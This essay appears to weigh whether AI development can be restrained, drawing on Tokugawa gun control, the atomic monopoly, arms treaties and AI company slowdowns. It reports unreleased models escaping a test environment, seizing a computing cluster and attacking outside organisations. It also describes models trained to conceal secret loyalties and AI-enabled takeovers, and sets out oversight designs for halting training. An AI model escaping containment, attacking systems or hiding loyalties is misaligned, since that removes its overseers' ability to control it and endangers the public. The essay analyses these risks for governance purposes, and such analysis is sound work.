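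Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes Amodei's denial matches what Amodei has always said in public, but doubts that this settles much. By his account, the alignment researcher Jan Leike also rejects handover, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use trusted AI systems to monitor the rest and keep people in charge. Barak's approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies dislike handover but have no workable alternative. The only option he knows of that is better than handover is not building superintelligence.

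A group of human guides would be trying to do just that, for as long as it took. Ball's own remedies partly resemble this. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, says he proposed restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objected that this would give a handful of companies, presumably including Ball's employer, a monopoly over AI.

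## Tokugawa Japan and the control of firearms

Japan is the nearest historical case of a small ruling group holding back a powerful technology for centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, controlled who could make and own guns, and Japanese guns hardly improved in that time. These controls broke down after 1853, when American warships arrived from a part of the world that had kept improving its weapons.

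Many English-speaking readers know a simpler story, in which Japan gave up guns and went back to swords. It comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Historians of Japan mostly reject this story. If they are right, the shoguns achieved something less dramatic than Perrin thought, but closer to what a group guiding AI would attempt.

### Guns in the civil wars

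According to the traditional account, Portuguese traders reached the island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlocks, guns that fire when a burning cord touches the powder. The local lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them. Within a decade, workshops in several regions were making guns, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry that oversees tourism (MLIT).

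Japan's lords had been fighting one another for generations and quickly saw the use of firearms. The Date family of Sendai, for example, included 100 gunners in its force for the invasion of Korea in 1592. Eight years later it sent 1,200 to the battle of Sekigahara, more than its spearmen and archers combined (Galindo García, 2026, *Tools and regalia*). So the shoguns were restraining a weapon that everyone in power had already seen win battles.

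### How the shoguns controlled guns

Tokugawa Ieyasu won at Sekigahara and became shogun, but some lords who had opposed him, such as the Mōri and the Shimazu, remained powerful. His government made it hard for them to rearm. In 1607 it declared Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Gunsmiths there had to report to Edo, the shogun's capital, before they sold anything, and officials warned them not to travel to other provinces or share their methods. The shogunate paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, which gave them less reason to sell in secret.

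Other rules kept the lords poor and under watch. They had to spend long periods in Edo at great expense and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards at checkpoints searched travellers for smuggled guns. The shoguns also restricted foreign trade, which made it hard for a lord to buy weapons abroad. By 1639 they had expelled the Portuguese and confined the Dutch to a small trading post at Nagasaki.

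Commoners faced separate rules. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, villagers could keep guns with a licence, usually for hunting or for frightening animals away from crops. Shogun Tsunayoshi extended these rules from the region around Edo to the whole country in the 1680s.

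Sources disagree about how few guns the official workshops made. According to lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post based largely on Perrin, the government in 1673 had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, an average of about 190 a year. Galindo García gives the same numbers as Nagahama's total for 1625 to 1673, which would be about eight a year. Either figure is tiny for a country whose lords had recently put thousands of gunners in the field. But neither includes Sakai, the other main centre, where yearly output rose from 290 guns in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s before it collapsed around 1700.

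### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Perrin claimed that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded (quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*). He put much of this down to the samurai, the warrior class, who valued the sword and hated a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He also hoped the episode would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. In a review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) thought Perrin told the story well but could not see how it proved his wider claim that an economy without growth can support a prosperous, civilised life.

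The most damaging evidence against Perrin is the number of guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) draws on Japanese historians' studies of local records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the villages there had 586. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide.

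Perrin quoted an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". A visitor's impression of one island is poor evidence against counts like these.

The samurai did not treat guns as shameful either. Galindo García describes how they turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret teachings. Eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

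Enomoto's historians also read Hideyoshi's order of 1588 differently. In their account, officials mainly sought swords, which marked a man as a warrior, and left guns alone in many places. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, one of the few large uprisings of the period, a lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

### Peace or policy

It is harder to say why gunmaking declined. The historian Peter Lorge, quoted by lupusyonderboy, says peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Conrad Totman, another historian, agrees that guns went out of style because the wars had ended. But Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately stopped the manufacture and improvement of guns.

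The timing gives Astroth some support. The last big campaign against Ieyasu's enemies ended in 1615 and the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, but gun output peaked in the 1650s and 1660s. If peace alone had ended the demand for guns, output should have fallen sooner. The two steepest drops followed new restrictions, imposed in 1657 and under Tsunayoshi.

But many buyers at the peak were probably villagers who wanted guns for their farms, so the drops are weak evidence of how much the lords wanted to rearm. Local gunsmiths also took business from the official centres, so total production fell less than official output did. Peace and policy probably helped to sustain each other, because lords with hostages in Edo and few new guns were less likely to start a war, and without a war they had less reason to pay for guns.

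However that dispute is resolved, military competition in guns nearly stopped. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which replaced the burning cord with a spark from a flint. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. Japan kept its old guns and barely developed better ones for two centuries. In an AI pause, people would probably also keep using the models they already had while someone prevented the development of the next generation.

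### Why so many guns did so little damage

Enomoto is mainly interested in why a country full of weapons had so little armed violence. Part of her answer is fear of punishment: under an order of 1610, if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, the authorities could kill everyone in the village. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Villagers protesting against their taxes might fire guns as signals, and lords who fired on them risked losing their legitimacy.

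Villages handled much of the daily control of guns. When one man asked to keep using his gun for another year, his neighbours, who thought him selfish, refused and gave it to someone they trusted more. Village control worked because a misused gun could kill only a few people and everyone nearby knew its owner. It would do little to control a technology with which one careless user could harm the whole country.

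### What kept rivals out

The shoguns' control over their lords was far from complete. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking at Kunitomo, one of the official centres, and then set up a hidden gun works. It operated until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT. This was a covert project in the sense used here, and it may have lasted for generations.

Officials also found many unlicensed guns. In Kishū, one survey counted about 7,000 guns for hunting and scaring animals, and officials confiscated about 8,000 more. The shogunate usually let lords run their own territories as long as they appeared to obey, so it had few ways to find out what they were hiding.

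Under a strict standard of exclusion, Sendai's workshop counts as a failure of the shogunate's gun controls. It did little harm because a stock of matchlocks could not defeat the shogun and all his allies. A plan for AI cannot rely on the same margin of safety, since a single hidden superintelligence might be enough to overturn the plan.

Exclusion also depended on conditions that the shoguns had not created. Japan is a group of islands, which made trade easier to police, and one government had authority over all the lords. After the failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s, Japan fought no major foreign war until the nineteenth century, and no neighbour with better weapons threatened it. Europeans disliked guns too, but Kirkus Reviews, summarising Perrin, says that their backlash came to nothing. A likely reason is that a European ruler who gave up guns would still have had many armed rival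 states nearby.

### When the outsider arrives

The shoguns could limit contact with Europe and America, but they could not stop weapons from improving there. This did them almost no harm for two centuries, then a great deal within a few years.

The shogunate had some warning. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan reported unfavourably on Edo's coastal defences. By then the shogunate was short of money and its gunmaking industry had withered. The lords could have helped, but rearming them meant giving weapons to the people the system existed to keep weak.

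In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry forced Japan to begin opening up, and the shogunate had to let the lords rearm. Romanchev (2024) notes that the many weapons Japan then imported were used in a civil war rather than against foreigners. That war accompanied the fall of the shogunate in 1868. The new government took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai.

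Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, points out that Japan avoided Western colonialism and quickly absorbed the technology of the Industrial Revolution. It could do this because it had time to buy foreign weapons and learn how to make them. A society that had stopped short of superintelligence might have no time to catch up if an outsider built it first.

A group restraining AI therefore needs either to include everyone capable of building superintelligence or to do enough research to respond to anyone it leaves out. That research would itself be dangerous, because it would keep the group's researchers close to building what they were trying to delay.

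### How the shoguns do on the four tests

The arrangement lasted 246 years, from the order of 1607 to Perry's arrival, and this is the best reason to take a plan of this length seriously. But one collapse in 246 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.4%, which would give a 300-year plan roughly a 30% chance of surviving. One case cannot settle the figure, and it may understate the risk because people study this case for how long it lasted. The danger also grew over time as foreign weapons and ships improved, much like the rising hazard in the earlier calculation.

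The shoguns did well on fidelity because their purpose was to keep their own family in power, and every new shogun inherited a personal interest in that. They disagreed about details. Tsunayoshi, for example, discouraged villagers from using live ammunition, and Yoshimune encouraged it again in the 1720s. But no shogun gained by arming his rivals. Their record offers little reassurance about a group guiding AI, because each generation of that group could gain enormous power by building what its predecessors had refused to build.

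The shoguns barely attempted progress in the sense used here. They were not working on any problem that had to be solved before better guns could arrive safely, and they had no plan for ending the restrictions. People benefited greatly from two centuries of peace, but the shoguns did not use that time to prepare for what ended it.

### Other technologies that societies declined to pursue

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has looked for technological restraint more widely. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines it as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He says that history contains a surprising number of promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. In an online comment, he said his survey had about 160 candidate cases, though many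 needed much more analysis.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower idea. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Tokugawa gun control doesn't fit this well, because the shoguns were protecting themselves from people who might use guns to overthrow them.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a better fit. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006. By 2026 the restraint had therefore lasted either 52 or 20 years. It may continue much longer, but a three-century plan would have to last about six times as long as even the 52 years.

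Most modern examples are also too recent to show whether people can resist a technology for centuries, because they can only resist it once it is a realistic option. These examples are better evidence about slowdowns of a decade or two. Some may not involve restraint at all. Early electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol cars simply because their batteries were poor.

These collections also can't show how often restraint fails, because their cases were chosen as examples of people holding back. Estimating the odds would require counting failed attempts too, including Europe's backlash against guns.

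## The American atomic monopoly and plans for a single AI project

The Tokugawa shoguns restrained guns at home while foreigners went on improving them. In 1945 the United States had the reverse problem. It alone had the most powerful weapon in the world, and its leaders had to decide what to do before another country caught up. Their monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from 16 July 1945, when scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own.

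Some people now want a single AI project, under one government or several, to gain a lead over everyone else and use it to proceed cautiously. The American atomic monopoly is the closest thing to a test of that idea.

### What the Americans expected

The people closest to the bomb disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

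Groves based his estimate largely on the supply of uranium ore. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain had secured nearly all the high-grade uranium they knew of, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and Groves believed the Soviet Union had little of its own. A defender of guided transitions would recommend much the same strategy of controlling the one input every builder needs. The strategy failed because the Soviets mined poorer ore in Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, though the shortage probably delayed their bomb.

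### What ended the monopoly

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet team copied for their first test. But the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have prolonged the American monopoly by perhaps two or three years.

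Stolen plans are useful only to people who can understand them. An account of Soviet espionage from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, describes the agents as little more than conveyor belts for information. Only Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and later a small council of scientists could judge what Fuchs and the others sent.

The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work at all, and everyone learned that from Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the bomb's use sped up the Soviet project and led Britain to restart its own, which it had merged into the Manhattan Project. An AI project that revealed a far more capable system would probably spur its rivals in a similar way, even if it kept all its methods secret.

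The American government tried to negotiate, though it could have tried to keep its monopoly by force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and was bringing its troops home from Europe while the Red Army stayed.

### The Baruch Plan

A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal, produced the first version of the American proposal. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the advisers followed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in recommending an international Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on most of the important work in atomic energy. The authority would prevent cheating mainly by owning the dangerous plants, and would rely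 less on inspection.

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents, presented his version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech, which ends with fourteen measures:

1. **General:** The Authority controls the whole field through ownership, licences, inspection and research, and otherwise interferes as little as possible with each country's economy.
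2. **Raw materials:** It surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. **Production plants:** It manages all production of fissionable material in dangerous quantities and owns the product.
4. **Explosives:** It alone may do research on atomic explosives.
5. **Distribution:** It spreads dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world.
6. **Safe activities:** Countries may run research reactors, make medical and scientific tracers and produce some power under licence.
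7. **Definitions:** It keeps revising the line between dangerous and safe work as science advances.
8. **Operations:** It runs any uranium or thorium plant that becomes capable of dangerous use.
9. **Inspection:** Since nobody else may lawfully do dangerous work, any such work outside the Authority is a clear warning.
10. **Access:** Its qualified representatives can enter and leave countries as their work requires.
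11. **Personnel:** It recruits competent people, from many countries as far as possible.
12. **Stages:** Control comes into effect in steps, which its charter sets out.
13. **Disclosure:** The United States reveals enough to allow discussion now, and the rest as the treaty and the Authority take effect.
14. **National bodies:** Each country's atomic agency is subordinate to the Authority wherever the Authority's work requires it.

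The Authority would have been a small group of guides in the sense used here. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge because he thought only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work. That lead would have kept the guides from falling behind outsiders, as the shoguns did, but it would also have made them the only people who knew how to build better bombs.

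Clause 9 is ingenious because an inspector who finds a dangerous plant only has to ask who runs it and doesn't need to work out what the owners intend.

Baruch also demanded swift punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence, and he insisted that no country be able to escape it by using its veto in the UN Security Council. He worried that a country that seized a working plant might need only 12 months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, whereas one starting from nothing might need several years.

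### Why it failed

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to verify compliance. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union submit to inspection while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Introducing control in stages reduced the risk at each step, but one side still had to go first.

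The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about the veto. Most UN members were closer to the United States, so without a veto the Soviet government could expect its opponents to decide when it deserved punishment.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the proposals were never adopted.

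Better terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that autumn. But he wanted the inspectors to work within the Security Council system, and he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme.

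American commitment was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe say the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946. They call the failure overdetermined, but warn against drawing too much from a single case. I think we can at least conclude that a shared understanding of the danger wasn't enough to make a rival accept guidance from the country in the lead, since both governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

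### Far fewer nuclear states than officials feared

*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the Soviet test effectively ended the chance of a central authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body, followed in 1957 and took only partial measures to stop the bomb from spreading.

The partial measures went better than many people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four when he spoke: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In 2026 there are nine: those four plus China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea all looked into building bombs and stopped.

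The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best modern evidence that a few governments can restrain a dangerous technology for decades. They did so partly by protecting their allies, who then had less need for bombs of their own, and partly by threatening to withdraw that protection.

If the standard is strictly whether other countries were kept from building the bomb, though, the record is poor. Six countries, including South Africa, have built their first bomb since Kennedy spoke, or about one every ten and a half years. At that rate, the chance of going ten years without a new nuclear state is 39%, and the chance of going a century is less than one in ten thousand. The world has so far survived each new nuclear state, but a plan to guide superintelligence may not have that margin of safety.

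### Which advantages AI shares

Several features of nuclear weapons made them easier to control, and AI has only some of them.

| Feature of nuclear weapons | Position with AI |
|---|---|
| Builders need enriched uranium or plutonium | Few companies can make the most advanced chips, but the chips have many lawful uses |
| Making the material takes large plants | The largest training runs need large data centres, but running a finished model takes far less |
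| Tests are hard to hide | A developer can test a model inside an ordinary-looking building |
| A stolen design still leaves the thief to make the material | A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the model itself |
| More bombs add little once a country can be sure of retaliating | Nobody has identified a level at which further improvement stops being useful |

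The American air force discovered the Soviet atomic test of 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far its owners have enriched their uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. This is why AI 2040 Plan A relies heavily on the United States and China inspecting each other's chips.

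Controlling AI would also cost more than controlling nuclear technology would have. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear. Private companies build most AI, and businesses around the world already use it. Baruch proposed international ownership of an industry that hardly existed, while a similar proposal for AI would now have to cover an established one.

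### How long arms agreements last

Governments have also tried to limit the weapons they already had. These are the lifespans of the main nuclear agreements:

| Treaty | In force | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 to now | 63 | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | 56 | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | United States withdrew |
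| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed one five-year extension, which they used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

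These six treaties have been in force for a combined 210 years, and two of them ended because a member withdrew. That is a yearly risk of about 1%, which is tolerable for a ten-year slowdown but, as calculated earlier, far too high for one lasting three centuries. Counting the two treaties that expired would double it, although those were never meant to be permanent.

Six treaties are too few to give a reliable estimate. The two that have lasted longest also require the least of the great powers, which can keep their nuclear weapons under both. A treaty can also stay in force without achieving its purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty continued after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

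### A design for a single AI project

The case for a national AI project rests partly on the risk of theft. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI. They concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They want any national project to have secure new data centres and to disrupt similar projects abroad.

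Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government could centralise AI development with less risk of disaster, but takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Her answer is one of the more serious attempts to use a lead to proceed more cautiously. She wants the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is and to remain willing to give up the race if the evidence suggests alignment is too hard.

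Under her design, any member of the technical staff can stop a training run by going to a designated colleague, who has no contact with the model while on this duty so that it can't manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and a Board makes the final decision. The President can also order a halt. Restarting takes a supermajority of the Board.

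The Board also votes before the main training begins, after it ends, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical teams have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. If they can't make one, the project goes no further. Nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

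The Board would get legal power from Congress, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. The Manhattan Project had a much weaker arrangement, in which four physicists advised a committee that could ignore them.

Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who build the AI from those who estimate its risks and those who track foreign rivals. Builders who want to move quickly have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. She also wants a fixed limit on how much AI can accelerate the project's research, since work that goes thirty times faster might need thirty times as many hours of human review.

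She concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a watertight safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. Until someone does, following her rules would delay AGI for an unknown length of time. The delay can continue only while her project stays ahead or its rivals also stop.

### How much caution a lead can buy

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

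Suppose a rival advances at a steady pace and the leading project slows to a fraction s of that pace. The rival then gains 1 − s months on the project every month, so:

time until the rival catches up = lead / (1 − s)

| Lead | Project stops | Project runs at half speed | Project runs at 90% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |
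| 14 months | 14 months | 2.3 years | 11.7 years |

These periods could be very useful to a company that needs a few more months of testing, but they are far too short for a transition lasting centuries. A project with a seven-month lead could stay ahead for 300 years only if it went no more than 0.2% slower than its rival.

The project might widen its lead by pooling the chips and researchers of several companies. It might also use AI to speed up its research. If that made progress ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. But a rival using the same methods would still reach the same point seven months later, and the project would have to take the risks that its lead was supposed to help it avoid.

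Theft could reduce the lead to almost nothing. Harris and Harris argue that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". They describe a scenario in which China steals what it needs from an American company on the verge of superintelligence, sabotages the company and finishes the work itself. They rely heavily on anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't easily check how far the spying has gone. But Fuchs got his information out of Los Alamos, a secret wartime laboratory, and the companies are much more open than it was.

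A joint project would bring in some rivals as members, but they would learn its methods and could leave with them. Britain did roughly this after the war, when Congress ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

The American atomic monopoly lasted about seven times as long as Chinese AI's average lag behind American AI, and the Americans still failed to secure a lasting arrangement. A project with a lead of months would have to use that lead to gain something more durable, such as a treaty limiting compute or the power to stop everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse hopes the advantage can be used peacefully and without taking away other countries' sovereignty, but says this may prove impossible. In that case, she would put diplomacy first. She also wants detailed plans in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack before the project is finished.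 If the United States pauses because of a serious danger, she wants it to tell China and, ideally, provide evidence that China can verify.

### When the guides are the danger

The Manhattan Project also shows that a project can continue after the reason people joined it has gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had made little progress, but hardly anyone followed him. Other scientists signed petitions and reports against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but the government used it anyway.

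Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that loyal AI systems, which could protect a regime from rebellion, could also let a few people, such as the leaders of an AI project, seize power with almost no human support.

A head of state might seize power openly by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside the project might do so secretly, by training a model to appear law-abiding while remaining loyal to that person. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass on this loyalty, and the armed forces might eventually depend on systems that shared it. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into computer systems and design weapons before anyone outside the group knew what it could do.

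Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to tell several other bodies what their systems can do and give those bodies access to the systems. In their view, governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to overthrow the state. Davidson and his co-authors advise against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

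These safeguards involve more people, which makes secrets harder to protect, just as the size of dath ilan's project did. Auditors could reduce this conflict, because they can test a model and read its records without being able to copy the model. Still, the project would need outsiders with enough access to discover a plot and enough power to stop it.

Hastings-Woodhouse's crisis plans cover an internal coup, which she says might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These measures could work against a rogue team of engineers, but they are much less reassuring if the plotter is the President, who commands the military.

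A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would be in danger too. They would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves.

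## Attempts by AI company leaders to slow their own companies

The leaders of an AI company can slow it down by stopping its training runs, which takes no treaty or military force. Whether they can keep the runs stopped depends on their staff, investors and rivals. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats.

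### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity and promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help the rival. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

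By late 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

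Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the board's decision. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

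The directors' motives are still in dispute. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, treats Altman's dismissal as a failed attempt by people who fear AI to get rid of him. But WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

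Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. These accounts are compatible with the review's main finding, because directors who can't trust what they hear about safety can't supervise it, even if they don't object to any particular product.

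No public evidence shows that OpenAI's board planned to slow the company down. The closest evidence is its choice of Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had said that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, people should aim for one or two. But he denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

The episode is better evidence about a board's control over its company than about slowing the company down. The directors could dismiss anyone, but they couldn't make the researchers stay, and a rival employer with plenty of compute was ready to take them. A board that halted an important training run for a year might face the same threat of departures. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

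In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. But the company now has more investors with more money at stake than in 2023, which would give them stronger reasons to resist a long halt.

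### From a dropped pledge to a shared letter

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise less than two and a half years later, in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June Anthropic announced that it would spend the coming months meeting governments, researchers and rivals to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who saw this as a business strategy to attract regulation while Anthropic kept racing.

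In July more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not commit anyone to slowing down now.

That same month, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic later reported less serious intrusions by its own models. Both companies then stopped some of their work, and each has since stopped more:

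| When in 2026 | What the company stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A few weeks |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
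| November to January | Anthropic: the main training run of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

### The September essay and what followed

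On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

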